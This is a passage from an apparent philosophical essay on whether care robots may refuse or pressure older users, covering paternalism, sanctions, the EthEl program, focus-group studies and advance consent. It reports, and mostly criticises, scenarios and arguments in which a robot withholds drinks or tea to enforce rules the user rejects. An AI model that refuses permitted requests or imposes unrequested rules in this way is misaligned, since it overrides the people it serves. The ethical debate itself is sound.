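It is less clear that withholding help improves recovery. In a 2008 trial by George Hornby and colleagues, 48 people who could walk after a stroke trained either with a robot that guided their legs through a symmetrical stride or with a therapist who helped only as needed. Those who trained with the therapist gained more walking speed. This suggests that too much guidance can limit recovery, although a therapist also differs from a robot in other ways.

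Reinkensmeyer's group tested Pneu-WREX in a trial published in 2012. They randomly assigned 26 people with long-standing arm weakness to 24 hours of either robot training or conventional tabletop exercises. The robot was designed to give slightly less help than it estimated its users needed. On a 66-point scale of arm movement, the robot group improved by 3.0 points on average and the other group by 0.9, a difference that fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.07).

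A much larger British trial, RATULS (2019), assigned 770 people with arm problems after a stroke to one of three groups: training with the MIT-Manus robot, which also adjusts its help to the patient; an intensive programme with a therapist; or usual care. After three months, about 44% of the robot group had met the trial's target for improvement, compared with 42% of those who had usual care. Assist-as-needed control seems to make patients work harder, but there is little evidence that robots using it achieve better results than usual care.

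Marie's case also differs in a more important way. Slacking is a drop in effort that the patient may not notice and would probably want to correct. Marie has decided to stay in her chair because walking hurts and she is afraid of falling, and she could explain that decision. A robot that rations her drinks overrules it, while a controller that reduces the force on a patient's arm during an exercise she has come to do doesn't overrule any decision of hers.

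The robot would also have much less information than an exoskeleton, which measures the error on every movement and can restore its help a moment later. If Marie does not go to the kitchen, the robot cannot detect why. She may be comfortable where she is, or her leg may be worse today.

A closer equivalent would be for the robot to walk beside her and carry the drink back, as her nurse has suggested. If she managed that for a week, it could offer to meet her halfway with the drink on days when she was tired, and could fetch it for her if she turned back. Marie would get less help as she needed less, without ever having to choose between pain and thirst.

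### A formula for autonomy

Wilson and Tickle-Degnen (2018), in *Towards a Computational Model of Dignity to Guide Autonomous Assistive Robots*, tried to base a measure of the user's autonomy on whether the robot gives the right amount of help. Their short workshop paper starts from a manual used by occupational therapists, which lists nine levels of assistance, from a few encouraging words at level 1 to doing the whole task at level 9. A robot would estimate how much help the person needs and choose the action whose level is closest.

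Their example is a person sorting pills into a grid. After her first mistake, the robot might rate her need for help at 2 and tell her she has made a mistake somewhere. If she hesitates and looks at the robot, it might raise the rating to 3 and suggest moving the blue pill. It would base its ratings on her progress, how long she has been stuck, her recent need, and signals such as a question or a confused look.

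The robot then scores the effect on her autonomy:

*autonomy = (c − |need − assistance|) / c*

Here *c* is the largest possible gap between need and assistance, and the vertical bars mean that only the size of the gap counts. A score of 1 means the assistance fits the need exactly.

On a scale from 0 to 10, *c* is 10. If a person's need is 6, the score is the same whether the robot gives 2 units of assistance or 10, because the gap is 4 in both cases and (10 − 4) / 10 is 0.6. With 2 units she is left struggling with a task she cannot finish, and with 10 the robot takes over a task she could partly do herself. Both may be bad for her, but she might strongly prefer one to the other.

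The formula does not include Marie's preferences. Suppose the robot estimates her need at 3, because she could walk to the kitchen with some support, and she tells it to bring her the drink, which counts as 9. The robot scores 0.4 if it obeys and 1, the maximum, if it refuses and offers to walk with her, so by this measure overruling her protects her autonomy best.

The estimate of need has a similar flaw. It keeps rising while the person makes no progress, so if she has decided not to sort her pills this morning, the robot would prompt her more firmly the longer she stuck to her decision.

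Wilson and Tickle-Degnen write that a robot should respect a user's choices while guiding her through essential treatment, and they present the formula as a first step. But the formula measures how well the robot's help fits the user's abilities, which is closer to supporting her independence than her autonomy. It could still be useful to a designer as long as the user had chosen the task. Someone who has asked for help learning to sort her pills probably wants as much help as she needs and no more.

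### Refusing as a sanction

The robot withholds Nina's tea because she wants it, and withholding any other service she valued would serve the same purpose. The tea is not harmful, and making it herself would not improve her manners.

This gives a fairly good test for telling a sanction from the other refusals. Grant Lamond argues that the distinctive wrong in a coercive threat is proposing to do something to a person because it is unwelcome to her. If Marie came to enjoy her walks to the kitchen, her robot's refusal would have worked perfectly, and if Emma stopped minding about the whisky, the clinic would have no reason to change its policy. The rule about Nina's tea is a sanction because it would be useless if she stopped minding.

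According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some philosophers hold that threatening to do something is wrong if and only if doing it would be wrong. On this view, a sanction needs no special justification. If the tea is only a favour, Nina's daughter may have the robot stop bringing it altogether, so she may also make it conditional. Blackmail is a problem for this view, because a blackmailer may threaten something he is entitled to do, such as reporting a crime. A favour can also become a means of control once someone depends on it.

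A sanction may be fair when it protects the person who imposes it. A cleaner who refuses to work for Nina is protecting herself, not trying to change Nina's behaviour. Draper and Sorell suggest that the daughter and the cleaners should arguably stand up for themselves instead of leaving it to the robot. A practical advantage is that Nina would hear the complaint from someone she had hurt, who could explain what was wrong and accept an apology.

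### How the focus groups judged Nina

Draper and Sorell wanted to know what likely users of such a robot and the people who care for them would think of the rule. Nine of their 21 focus groups met in France, six in the Netherlands and six in the United Kingdom. The 123 participants comprised three groups: 55 older people, 30 relatives or friends who cared for an older person, and 38 paid carers. All three kinds of group gave a similar range of responses.

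Many participants first wondered whether the stroke had caused Nina's rudeness. If it had, they thought it would be hard to hold her responsible, so her daughter and carers should be tolerant and the robot should simply obey. Others noticed that she was polite to her friends, which suggested that she could control herself when she wanted to. Participants disagreed about what should follow if she could.

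Some participants approved of the rule because they thought it would benefit Nina, who might keep her cleaners and see more of her daughter if she were more pleasant. Others approved because they thought rudeness was wrong in general, even towards a machine, and one older British participant would have kept the rule permanently. Some just wanted to protect the daughter and the carers, and thought it acceptable to use the robot for this if it worked.

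Many participants pointed out that the robot was only a machine and could not suffer. A few saw this as an advantage, because Nina could take out her anger on it without hurting anyone. A Dutch paid carer called it "ideal for getting rid of all your aggression". This assumes that shouting at the robot would relieve her anger and not become a habit, which nobody in the study could know.

Others were strongly against the rule. One British participant said that a robot should not treat a woman of seventy like a naughty child, and another called the demand for a "please" before a cup of tea "infantilising". A French participant thought that the robot was there to help Nina, and that her daughter could visit less often if she didn't like how Nina behaved. Some of this resistance was specific to the robot. Participants often disagreed about whether coercive behaviour by people in the other scenarios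 was reasonable, but they did not react to it in the same way.

Draper and Sorell found that participants' objections tended to concern Nina's character. They disapproved of how she treated people but felt that changing her rudeness meant changing who she was. Draper and Sorell see a tension in these responses, because if the stroke makes Nina rude and she cannot help it, her rudeness does not express her autonomy, and respect for her autonomy is not a reason to put up with it. Compassion might be a reason, but her daughter, who feels less free to walk away than a cleaner does, deserves compassion too.

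They also question the assumption that the robot is a servant and steps out of its role when it refuses an order. In their view, its job is to rehabilitate Nina or keep her independent under a plan she has agreed to, so the standards of rehabilitation apply rather than her momentary wishes. This reply is more convincing for Marie's exercise than for Nina's manners, and they accept that using a robot to enforce social norms is more controversial.

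Draper and colleagues report, for the older people's groups only, that the Dutch participants valued politeness much more, even to a robot, and were more willing to accept the rule. But only two of these groups, with ten people in all, were in the Netherlands. That is far too few to support a conclusion about Dutch attitudes, particularly since one confident speaker can influence a whole group.

The same caution applies to the study as a whole. Focus groups can bring out people's reasons, but not how common each opinion is in the population, and Draper and Sorell do not claim otherwise. They could not afford to translate every French and Dutch transcript, and they accept that this will have affected reliability, although they discussed the interpretation with the people who ran the groups. The participants were also judging a short story, so someone who approves of the rule might feel differently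 when thirsty, or someone who finds it insulting might get used to it.

Some participants feared that the robot would not be able to tell a rude request from an urgent one. Somebody who is choking, in pain or about to fall is likely to shout rather than say please, so the cues the robot would use to detect rudeness are also signs that it should come at once. Sudden bad temper in an older person can even be a symptom of illness.

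Better software would reduce the risk but not remove it. If one of Nina's sharp requests each month is urgent and the robot recognises 95% of the urgent ones, it would still ignore her in an emergency about once every 20 months. It would be safer for the robot to respond to every request first, find out what is wrong, and apply the rule, if at all, only to a short list of things that can wait, such as tea. The robot would still have to go to Nina when she shouted, so she would have its attention before she said please.

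## Paternalism for the sake of long-term interests

Marie's nurse wants her leg to heal, and Emma's doctor wants her to live longer. If a robot rationed Marie's drinks or refused to bring Emma whisky, they could defend it by pointing to how much better off she would be in a year or in five. That would be a defence of paternalism. In Gerald Dworkin's well-known definition, one person acts paternalistically towards another if three things are true:

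1. He does something, or fails to do something, that interferes with her liberty or autonomy.
2. He does so without her consent.
3. He does so only because he believes it will improve her welfare or otherwise promote her interests, values or good.

A robot that tells Marie that walking helps ulcers heal leaves the decision to her, so it is not being paternalistic. Rationing her drinks is paternalistic unless she has agreed to it.

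Louis's case is less clear because of the word "only". Jenkins and Draper (2015), in *Care, Monitoring, and Companionship*, report that some paid carers in the ACCOMPANY focus groups suspected his relatives of wanting to stop the poker to protect their inheritance. If the carers were right, the relatives would not be acting paternalistically, even if they claimed it was for his own good. Most families probably have several motives, so it helps to ask whether Louis's own good would alone justify blocking the poker, and to consider his relatives' interests separately.

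Philosophers distinguish soft from hard paternalism. In *On Liberty* (1859), Mill imagines a man about to step onto an unsafe bridge when there is no time to warn him. Mill thinks a bystander may pull him back, because the man does not want to fall into the river. This is soft paternalism, which interferes only with choices that are uninformed or involuntary. If the man knows about the danger and still wants to cross, only a hard paternalist would keep holding him back.

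A robot will often be unable to determine whether a choice is voluntary. Sorell and Draper discuss a robot whose user orders it to release him over the side of a high balcony. They think it should refuse even though the request might be competent and autonomous, because the robot would not normally be able to tell whether it was.

Paternalism can also concern a person's means or her ends. If Marie wants her ulcers to heal quickly and wrongly believes that sitting still is the best way, a robot that gets her walking corrects her means. If she knows that walking would speed up healing but cares more about avoiding pain, the same robot overrides her ends. Paternalism about means can still be hard paternalism. Suppose Emma wants to give up drinking but asks a robot for whisky, knowing that it will prevent this. Refusing her would serve her own end, but it would be hard paternalism if her request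 was voluntary.

*The Problem of Ableist Paternalism in Assistive Robotics* (Ghosh, Liedo and Riek, 2024) separates the benefit a robot is meant to provide from how it provides it. So if Marie wants her leg to heal but rejects the rationing, the rationing is still paternalistic.

### The argument from long-term interests

The case for overruling a user for her own good goes roughly as follows:

1. The user's conduct damages her long-term interests.
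2. The people who set up the robot know this better than she does.
3. The robot's behaviour-shaping will change her conduct for the better.
4. Nothing less intrusive would do so.
5. The gain to her outweighs the interference.
6. Therefore, they may have the robot shape her conduct against her will.

Sarah Conly sets out similar conditions for paternalistic laws in *Against Autonomy* (2013), which defends far more paternalism than most philosophers accept. She thinks a government may stop people from smoking, for example, because smoking defeats smokers' own goals. She also requires such a law to work, to do more good than harm and to be the most efficient way of achieving its aim. She relies on psychological evidence that people make predictable mistakes about risk and the future.

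The damage to long-term interests is clearest in Emma's case, since heavy drinking can damage the liver and the brain. Marie's ulcers may heal more slowly if she stays in her chair, prolonging her pain and her risk of infection. Louis's falls have already harmed him. In the scenario, he recently lay on the floor for some time and got a bladder infection. But nothing suggests that he loses more at poker than he can afford, and Dutch paid carers pointed out that the story does not describe him as addicted. His relatives could reply that gamblers often get into trouble gradually. That is a reason to watch for signs of trouble, but the mere possibility does not justify blocking his poker, because it exists for everyone who plays.

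Mill objects that people know their own feelings and circumstances far better than anyone else does. Although the nurse knows how ulcers heal, Marie is the one who knows how much walking hurts and how much she would mind another month of bandages. Conly could reply that Marie may be bad at imagining an infection she has never had. The natural remedy is for the nurse to describe one to her.

Relatives may also overestimate what they know. Louis's daughters-in-law took away his walking sticks to make him use a frame. Participants worried that he might try to walk without support, and most thought the family should have consulted a professional.

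The doctor's knowledge makes less difference in Emma's case, because Emma has already heard the prognosis. A better argument for refusing her is that her craving may make the request less than voluntary. Joel Feinberg held that the more serious and irreversible the likely harm, the stronger the evidence of voluntariness we should demand. On this view, somebody could reasonably check whether Emma's request reflects a settled decision. A clinician who talked to her when she was sober could do this much better than a robot that hears her ask for whisky at nine in the evening.

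**Effectiveness.** Marie might respond to rationing by walking more, but she might also drink less or send the robot back. Jenkins and Draper warn that reducing older people's control may make them more likely to reject a robot. A French paid carer in their study observed that children sometimes force an aid on their parents, who end up using nothing. Blocking poker on the robot would not stop Louis from playing on a telephone. An alert after a fall is more likely to work, because Louis only needs to be found. Refusing Emma whisky could stop her drinking if nobody else brought her any, but that alone would not make the refusal effective, because sudden withdrawal is dangerous.

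The premise that no less intrusive method would work is often the hardest to defend. A Dutch paid carer suggested letting Marie change her exercise times a little, and a British paid carer suggested that Marie and her nurse look at the robot's records together. Louis's robot could wait ten minutes before calling anyone, to give him time to get up.

A nurse might object that trying gentler methods wastes time while the damage continues. The strength of this objection depends on how quickly the damage happens. Marie could try a flexible timetable for two weeks with little harm, but someone must check immediately whether Louis is unconscious.

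Sorell and Draper argue that autonomy should normally take priority over safety when the worst likely result is minor, or even serious but tolerable, harm. For example, an older person may prefer a week of bruises to staying seated. They suggest letting such a user turn off the robot's walking-frame reminders. They accept that a fall which is minor at 45 may not be minor at 90, but want to keep the threshold for interfering high, because otherwise concern for safety could take over an older person's life.

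This supports letting Louis decide about ordinary falls. But if he has been on the floor for ten minutes and does not answer the robot, it cannot tell whether he is refusing help or has lost consciousness. Calling someone is then soft paternalism, and could easily save his life. Most of the focus groups went further and would not have let him turn the alert off completely. Keeping it on against his wishes would be hard paternalism if he understood the risk and could still answer the robot, and his relatives would need a stronger justification than uncertainty about what he wants.

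Louis's relatives might appeal to their own interests instead. His daughters-in-law took turns staying with him because of his infection. Jenkins and Draper think that carers' interests should sometimes take precedence over an older person's, and that a trivial interest such as online gambling should give way to a carer's interest in not inheriting debt problems. The principle seems right, but it is not an argument about what is good for Louis. It also supports less than his relatives want, since he has no known debts and inheriting less money is different from inheriting debt.

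### Limiting autonomy now to protect it later

The same argument can appeal to autonomy instead of health. Jenkins and Draper conclude that carers may limit older people's autonomy in the short term to protect it in the longer term. Their main evidence is that focus-group participants were open to carers limiting autonomy for safety, especially where this might secure autonomy later. This shows that some potential users and carers find such limits acceptable, but Jenkins and Draper say little about why these participants would be right.

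Emma's case provides the best argument for this kind of paternalism. If she keeps drinking heavily, she may damage her brain so badly that she can no longer make important decisions. Refusing her a drink tonight takes one decision away from her but may preserve her ability to make many others later.

Marie, by contrast, may lose some of her ability to walk if her ulcers get worse, but she will still be able to decide how to live. Her loss of independence would reduce her autonomy only indirectly, perhaps because she would have to move into a care home that made decisions for her. A serious fall could threaten Louis's autonomy in the same indirect way, but his poker hardly threatens it at all. The argument is therefore weaker for most re-enablement than it looks, because it depends on treating independence and autonomy as the same thing.

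Bioethics Today's *The Promises and Challenges for Ethical Carebots* describes research on robots intended to help people with mild cognitive impairment keep their "long-term autonomy and independence". This impairment is a greater decline than ageing normally brings, and it affects nearly 22% of Americans aged 65 and over. A user with this condition may be at real risk of losing autonomy, but she may also have difficulty with some present decisions. If she does, a soft paternalist could justify helping her with those decisions without trading her present autonomy for her future autonomy.

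The argument also assumes that autonomy is a quantity we should maximise. Suppose we could score from 0 to 10 how far Emma governs her own life. If nobody interferes, she scores 10 for three years, then 2 for the next seven because drinking has damaged her brain. If the robot refuses her whisky, she scores 8 for all ten years. The totals are 44 and 80, so if we should maximise her autonomy, the robot should refuse.

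Philosophers disagree about whether this is the right way to think about autonomy:

- **Mill** thought that we may reason with a person or plead with her for her own good, but not force her. Part of his reason was that people develop their abilities by making their own choices. He made an exception for selling oneself into slavery, because that gives up liberty entirely. A defender of short-term limits might extend the exception to Emma, but she is only risking her future freedom, and Marie is not giving hers up at all.
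- **Feinberg**, in *Harm to Self* (1986), compared personal autonomy to the sovereignty of a state. A state that governs itself badly keeps its right to govern, even if its decisions make it weaker. In the same way, a person has a claim to make her own voluntary choices, including ones that will leave her with less autonomy later.
- **Conly** thinks autonomy matters less than this. If interfering helps people to reach their own goals at an acceptable cost, they should not be left to fail. She could defend refusing Emma's whisky by appealing to Emma's own wish to be healthy, without claiming that the refusal promotes autonomy.
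- **Seana Shiffrin** argues that paternalism substitutes one person's judgement for another's on matters that are properly the other person's to decide. The insult lies in treating her judgement as inferior, so it remains even if the interference increases her autonomy later. On this view, Louis's relatives could be paternalistic even if they were thinking of their inheritance, provided they took over his spending because they thought they would manage it better.
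- **Daniel Groll** distinguishes giving great weight to what someone wants from treating her decision as having authority. If the nurse lets Marie stay in her chair only because an argument would upset her and slow her recovery, she has counted Marie's wishes as one factor in Marie's welfare. She has not recognised that the decision was Marie's to make.

If the aim is to maximise total autonomy, it is hard to explain why we may not restrict one person to increase the autonomy of others. Making Marie fetch her own drinks might free her nurse to help three other people live as they choose, but that would not justify rationing her drinks. A defender could reply that we should make such trades only within one life. But a reason for that limit is presumably that each person has a claim to govern her own life, and she could use the same claim to object to a trade within it.

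The view that autonomy is only a claim also has difficulties, because Emma might lose the ability to make any such claim. The most plausible response is to treat this risk as a reason to check very carefully whether her choice is voluntary, and perhaps to delay the drink during the check. This allows a temporary refusal without allowing carers to overrule every choice that might reduce a user's options.

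Any such refusal also needs an end date, because calling it "short-term" is misleading if the robot can make the same argument again every morning. Marie is 78, and a year of rationing might take up much of the time she has left to enjoy the promised freedom.

### Later endorsement

Someone who interferes with another person's choices may hope that the person will eventually thank them. In a 1972 article, Dworkin described parental paternalism as a bet that the child will later see that the restrictions were wise. Marie's nurse might make a similar bet. Suppose that after six months of rationing, Marie says she is glad the robot made her walk.

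She may be right, particularly if her leg has healed. But six months with the robot may have changed what she values or how she remembers her old life. She may be making the best of something she could not prevent, or worried that she will lose the robot if she complains. In these cases, the shaping would have produced her gratitude whether or not the shaping was right.

Suppose that 80% of users become grateful when the interference was right, and 70% do when it was wrong. An observer who was 50% confident that the interference was right should become about 53% confident after hearing Marie's thanks. If only 20% of wrongly treated users became grateful, the same thanks should raise the observer's confidence to 80%.

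Researchers could strengthen the evidence by asking Marie some time after the robot had been switched off, and by choosing an interviewer who could not affect her care. She would need to know how the robot had influenced her, including any methods she had not noticed. It would help if she was glad for reasons she already had before the robot arrived, such as wanting to walk to a friend's house. Her willingness to go through it again would be stronger evidence than a polite thank-you.

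The researchers should also interview people who returned their robots, because a survey of those who kept them would miss many of the angriest users. They could compare users the robot pressed to walk with similar users it only advised, to see whether the pressure added anything.

Even very good evidence of this kind would mainly confirm that the nurse had judged Marie's interests correctly, and would not settle whether the nurse was entitled to act on that judgement when Marie refused. Feinberg, Shiffrin and Groll would all say that a person can be glad of a result and still have a complaint about who made the decision.

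### Ableist and ageist assumptions

The argument so far rests on the assumption that carers and designers make honest, if fallible, judgements about what is good for a user. Ghosh and colleagues argue that prejudice often distorts these judgements when the user is disabled. They define ableist paternalism as paternalism that assumes disabled people need someone to help, save or tutor them just because they are disabled. It can be kind and sympathetic, which makes it harder to recognise.

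Ghosh and colleagues give the example of an older woman who has had a stroke and now has difficulties with memory, vision and balance. She lives alone, several hours from her son, and has refused both a nurse and assisted living. He offers her a robot that would monitor her health and send him alerts, which she does not want. They ask whether he is responding to a real danger or overprotecting her because of prejudices about her new impairments. They accept that good care can involve overriding someone's decision, as carers of people with dementia sometimes have to do for safety.

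One objection to the premise that other people know better is that there is evidence that non-disabled people often misjudge how bad life with an impairment is. In interviews that Gary Albrecht and Patrick Devlieger published in 1999, more than half of the people with serious disabilities described their quality of life as good or excellent. Some may have lowered their expectations, but if a designer assumed that all of them had, no disabled person could correct him.

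The critique also casts doubt on the premise that nothing less intrusive would work. Ghosh and colleagues draw on disability scholars who want to change inaccessible surroundings instead of trying to fix the disabled person. They cite stair-climbing wheelchairs, an impressive technology that leaves the building inaccessible. In Marie's home, a handrail and a chair halfway to the kitchen might reduce her fear of falling more than any pressure from a robot. A team that began by asking how to make Marie comply could easily overlook these changes.

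A user's age can distort judgements in a similar way. The Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Paternalistic AI*, which summarises a paper by Cristina Voinea, Tenzin Wangmo and Constantin Vica, asks readers to imagine being thirty and taking a bath after work. Sensors alert the family because the bath has lasted longer than usual. A digital assistant then objects to a glass of wine and threatens to notify the family and a doctor unless the wine goes back in the fridge. Most thirty-year-olds would find this intolerable, but many people see similar monitoring as a sensible way to keep an eighty-year-old safe.

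Voinea and her co-authors attribute part of the difference to a stereotype of older people as warm and likeable but incompetent, forgetful and fragile. This stereotype can lead to pity and a wish to help, and so to paternalism. They argue that designers can build the stereotype into AI systems through their own beliefs or the data they use.

Eighty-year-olds are more likely than younger people to have fallen in the bath, which is a good reason to offer them an alarm but not to assume that they are worse at deciding whether to have one. A thirty-year-old with epilepsy might be at greater risk, and people would still expect her to choose her own precautions. Similarly, Sorell and Draper argue that a middle-aged man's reliance on his daughter for meals and laundry does not normally entitle her to choose his companions, and they see no reason to treat a mentally capable older person differently.

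Neither critique shows that a particular carer is prejudiced. Ghosh and colleagues' paper outlines a research programme, including a planned checklist for designers, and does not measure how common ableist paternalism is. Marie's nurse may be right about ulcers. But she could check her judgement by asking whether she would ration the drinks of a forty-year-old who had hurt his leg playing football and preferred to stay on the sofa. If she would not, she needs to explain why Marie's age makes a difference.

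### EthEl: a program that decides when to remind

Some researchers have tried to build software that weighs health against autonomy. Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, developed EthEl, an eldercare program, and later installed its ethical principle in Nao, a small humanoid robot. As they explain in Scientific American, Nao uses the principle to decide how often to remind a patient to take a medicine. It can also notify an overseer, usually a doctor, if the patient keeps refusing.

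The Andersons began with the case of a health worker whose patient refuses treatment. The worker can accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind. The worker has three duties, which are to avoid harm, to benefit the patient and to respect her autonomy. The Andersons rated each action from +2 to −2 on how far it satisfies or violates each duty.

In one case, a patient refuses an antibiotic that would almost certainly cure an infection likely to kill him. The Andersons do not count his decision as fully autonomous because he refuses out of an irrational fear of medicines.

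| Duty | Try again | Accept the refusal | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid harm | +2 | −2 | +4 |
| Benefit the patient | +2 | −2 | +4 |
| Respect autonomy | −1 | +1 | −2 |

The Andersons gave a machine-learning program four such cases, with the answers they took ethicists to agree on, and it searched for a rule that would produce all four answers. Under the rule it found, the worker should try again if the patient's decision is not fully autonomous and accepting it would involve either any harm or a severe loss of benefit. Compared with accepting the decision, trying again must score no more than 2 points worse on autonomy, and either at least 1 point better on harm or at least 3 points better on benefit. The patient with the irrational fear meets these conditions, so the worker should try again.

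If the same patient refused because of a long-standing religious belief, accepting his decision would score +2 on autonomy, and the difference would be −3. The rule would then require the worker to accept the refusal. Adding up the differences would give 4 + 4 − 3 = 5 in favour of trying again, so EthEl's rule does not maximise a total. Under the rule, no amount of benefit can outweigh a fully autonomous refusal, which is similar to Feinberg's view.

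EthEl also takes time into account when issuing reminders. A doctor enters how much harm missing a dose could do and how long that harm would take to develop. Suppose missing Marie's antibiotic could cause 2 points of harm after four hours. Each hour, the score for reminding her rises by half a point and the score for not reminding her falls by half a point, so the gap grows by 1. If the difference on autonomy is −2, the robot reminds her after one hour. With a less important medicine that could cause only 1 point of harm after ten hours, the gap would grow by 0.2 an hour and the robot would wait five hours. If she ignores the reminders, a similar calculation determines when the robot notifies the doctor.

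This is a sensible way to time a reminder, and the doctor can see exactly why the robot gave it. The rating for autonomy is the problem. Suppose we apply the rule to Marie's refusal to walk. If someone rates her refusal as fully autonomous, the robot must accept it. If they think her fear of falling makes it slightly less autonomous, the rating drops by one point and the robot may keep trying to change her mind. The robot cannot measure autonomy, so a person has to enter the rating. Someone who already thinks older people are timid or confused could get the answer they expect by entering a 1 instead of a 2.

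EthEl also gives no support to the harsher methods. The Andersons did not allow for a maximum violation of autonomy, because they would not force a patient to take a treatment. EthEl's rule is about whether to speak to the patient again, so a designer cannot use it to decide whether a robot should withhold her tea.

Anderson, Anderson and Berenz (2018), in *A Value-Driven Eldercare Robot*, extended the approach to a robot with more tasks, such as charging its battery and keeping a patient company. Its duties include preventing the patient from staying still for too long, which is close to what Marie's nurse wants. Warning a patient counts as a 1-point violation of autonomy, and notifying an overseer counts as a 2-point violation. Anderson and colleagues think that ethicists can agree on principles for such robots, because people are more likely to agree about how machines should treat them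 than about how they should treat one another.

### Asking people to choose the rules

Dieter Vanderelst and Jurgen Willems tested a way of choosing a robot's rules by asking ordinary people. They recruited Americans online and analysed answers from 223 of them. The participants read about Annie, who refuses to take her medicine, and judged what a care robot might do about it.

Six of the twelve possible actions affected her privacy, such as recording the refusal or telling her doctor. The other six affected her autonomy and ranged from accepting her decision to physically restraining her. Vanderelst and Willems also varied the illness she would develop without the medicine, choosing eight non-fatal conditions. Their published severity ratings were between 0.003 and 0.778 on a scale where 0 is full health and 1 is equivalent to death.

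The participants first ranked the actions by how seriously they violated privacy or autonomy. Vanderelst and Willems measured agreement with Kendall's W, which runs from 0 for no agreement to 1 for complete agreement. It was 0.37 for privacy and 0.64 for autonomy. When participants judged which actions were permissible, more than 75% gave the same answer for about half of the combinations of action and illness. Vanderelst and Willems derived five rules from the areas of agreement:

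- The robot should always repeat its request that Annie take the medicine.
- It should never physically restrain her.
- If she would develop acute schizophrenia, it should not simply do nothing.
- For the most severe conditions, it should record her decision and inform a doctor or someone she trusts.
- For the less severe conditions, it should never restrict her autonomy.

Participants disagreed about the harder questions of minor intrusions into privacy when the illness was mild and restrictions on Annie's autonomy when the illness was severe. This gives some reason to doubt that people will readily agree about how machines should treat them. Vanderelst and Willems suggest that people might agree more about a real robot in a specific setting, because the participants had to guess at many details of the story.

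The participants heard only what would happen to Annie's health, not why she refused. The Andersons' rule treats a refusal based on religious belief differently from one based on irrational fear. Some participants may have imagined a confused woman and others a well-informed one, so we cannot tell from their answers whether they accepted hard paternalism or only the soft kind.

The participants were also between 19 and 67, with a median age of 34. Most of them were deciding what a robot may do to someone else, and any stereotypes they held about illness or age could have ended up in the rules. A designer could start by asking people who live with these conditions. But even if three-quarters of them agreed that a robot may tell a doctor about a patient's refusal, Annie, whose refusal the robot would be reporting, might disagree.

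## Consent given in advance, its withdrawal, and who may give it

Annie's own agreement would justify the robot's rules better than the votes of strangers could. If she had asked the robot to tell her doctor whenever she refused her medicine, telling the doctor would not be paternalistic on Dworkin's definition, because the robot would have her consent. Draper and Sorell rely on this kind of agreement to defend robots that press their users or refuse to help them. Such agreement is harder to rely on when the user changes her mind, or when somebody else agreed for her.

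### Draper and Sorell's argument from rehabilitation

The comparison that Draper and Sorell draw between a care robot and a physiotherapist is part of a longer argument, which runs roughly as follows:

1. A care robot is not simply its user's servant. It is part of a plan to rehabilitate her or keep her independent.
2. So the standards of rehabilitation should govern how it treats her, and not whatever she wants at the moment.
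3. Those standards permit "no gain without pain" if the treatment does more good than harm, the harm is minimal, and the patient agrees to both the ends and the means.
4. The same conditions would justify a machine with the same safeguards.
5. Therefore, a care robot may press its user, and sometimes refuse her requests, under a plan that meets these conditions.

Whether the robot is a servant depends on what the supplier told the user and what she accepted, not on the hardware. The same Care-O-bot could be a servant in one home and a rehabilitation partner in another. Draper and Sorell assume that the user consented to having the robot in her home and knew its functions before she agreed, including keeping her in touch with social norms. Nina's scenario includes no information on either point.

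To support the second premise, they appeal to the "sick role", the idea that other people excuse a patient from some ordinary duties, such as working and being polite, and expect her to cooperate with treatment in return. This does little to support Nina's rule, because politeness is one of the duties they say illness excuses. They could answer that rehabilitation should restore as much as possible of a patient's earlier life, including getting on with people. But Nina had her stroke two years ago and is usually polite to her friends, so it is unclear how much of this she needs to relearn.

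Draper and Sorell find the enforcement of social norms more controversial because it falls on the boundary between what autonomy protects and the cooperation that a rehabilitation plan can require. In their view, autonomy protects, among other things, being nasty and taking the consequences. They still conclude that programming like Nina's may be acceptable as part of such a plan.

### Nina's demand for reprogramming

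Nina now insists that somebody reprogram the robot. Whatever she accepted when it arrived, she no longer agrees to the means. The argument holds only if she agrees to both the means and the ends.

The comparison with physiotherapy supports enforcing the rule while Nina accepts it, but it also supports removing the rule when she no longer does. A patient who shouts "stop" during a painful stretch may only be complaining, so a good physiotherapist will ask whether she wants to rest or give up the exercise. If she says she wants to give it up, he has to stop. A robot with the same safeguards would have to stop enforcing the rule once Nina had made clear that she wanted it removed.

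Draper and Sorell might reply that Nina gave her general consent to a plan, which would be useless if every passing wish could suspend it. They would be right that a patient does not have to approve each exercise. Millar (2016), in *An Ethics Evaluation Tool for Automating Ethical Decision-Making*, gives the example of intensive care, where a nurse can decide how to give the drugs without asking again once a patient has consented to a course of treatment. But staff must consult the patient or her representative if the course changes. If Marie agreed to a robot that encourages her to walk, it could change the time or wording of its reminders without asking her. Rationing her drinks would be a different treatment and would need a new agreement.

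General consent therefore explains why Nina's robot need not ask permission before each refusal, but not why it may keep refusing after she has said she wants the refusals to end.

Millar also describes a patient, Jane, who has had an implanted defibrillator for almost ten years. The device shocks her heart when it detects a dangerous rhythm, and it has saved her life twice. She is now dying of cancer and wants it turned off so that it does not shock her painfully as she dies. Her physician refuses because he regards this as a kind of assisted suicide. Jane presumably welcomed the device when she got it, but that seems to count for very little against what she wants now. Nina has much less at stake, but refusing her also does much less good.

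### Ulysses contracts

People sometimes give consent because they expect to withdraw it later. In Homer's *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He has his crew tie him to the mast and tells them to ignore him if he begs for release. Philosophers call this kind of agreement a Ulysses contract.

Psychiatrists use a version called a self-binding directive, in which a patient consents in advance to compulsory admission or treatment during a future crisis. According to *Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives*, the patient signs it with a member of the treatment team and cannot revoke it in the circumstances it covers. In the standard case, bipolar disorder, a patient who becomes manic may overspend, harm herself and refuse the treatment she asked for when she was well. By then she has often lost the capacity to decide about treatment,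 though she can expect to regain it.

Nina's situation is different because nothing suggests that she has lost the capacity to decide about the rule. She understands it and objects to it. *Against Ulysses contracts for patients with borderline personality disorder* discusses contracts meant to bind a patient who will most likely still be legally competent when she resists. Such contracts are harder to defend because the usual reason for overriding a patient's objection is that she has lost the capacity to decide, and that reason is missing here.

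*Binding the Self* (2023) proposes that a person has the authority to bind her later self only if her present wish expresses the values she will still hold later better than her later wish does. Suppose Emma resolves to stop drinking and tells her robot to refuse her whisky in the evenings. If she asks for a glass on a bad evening but still cares about staying sober, her earlier instruction may express her values better than the request does. *Addressing Akrasia in Childhood, Adolescent and Young Adult Cancer Survivors* considers a similar use of Ulysses contracts, for patients who act against their own better judgement. It raises the question of whether people should be able to submit, even voluntarily, to something that temporarily takes away part of their freedom.

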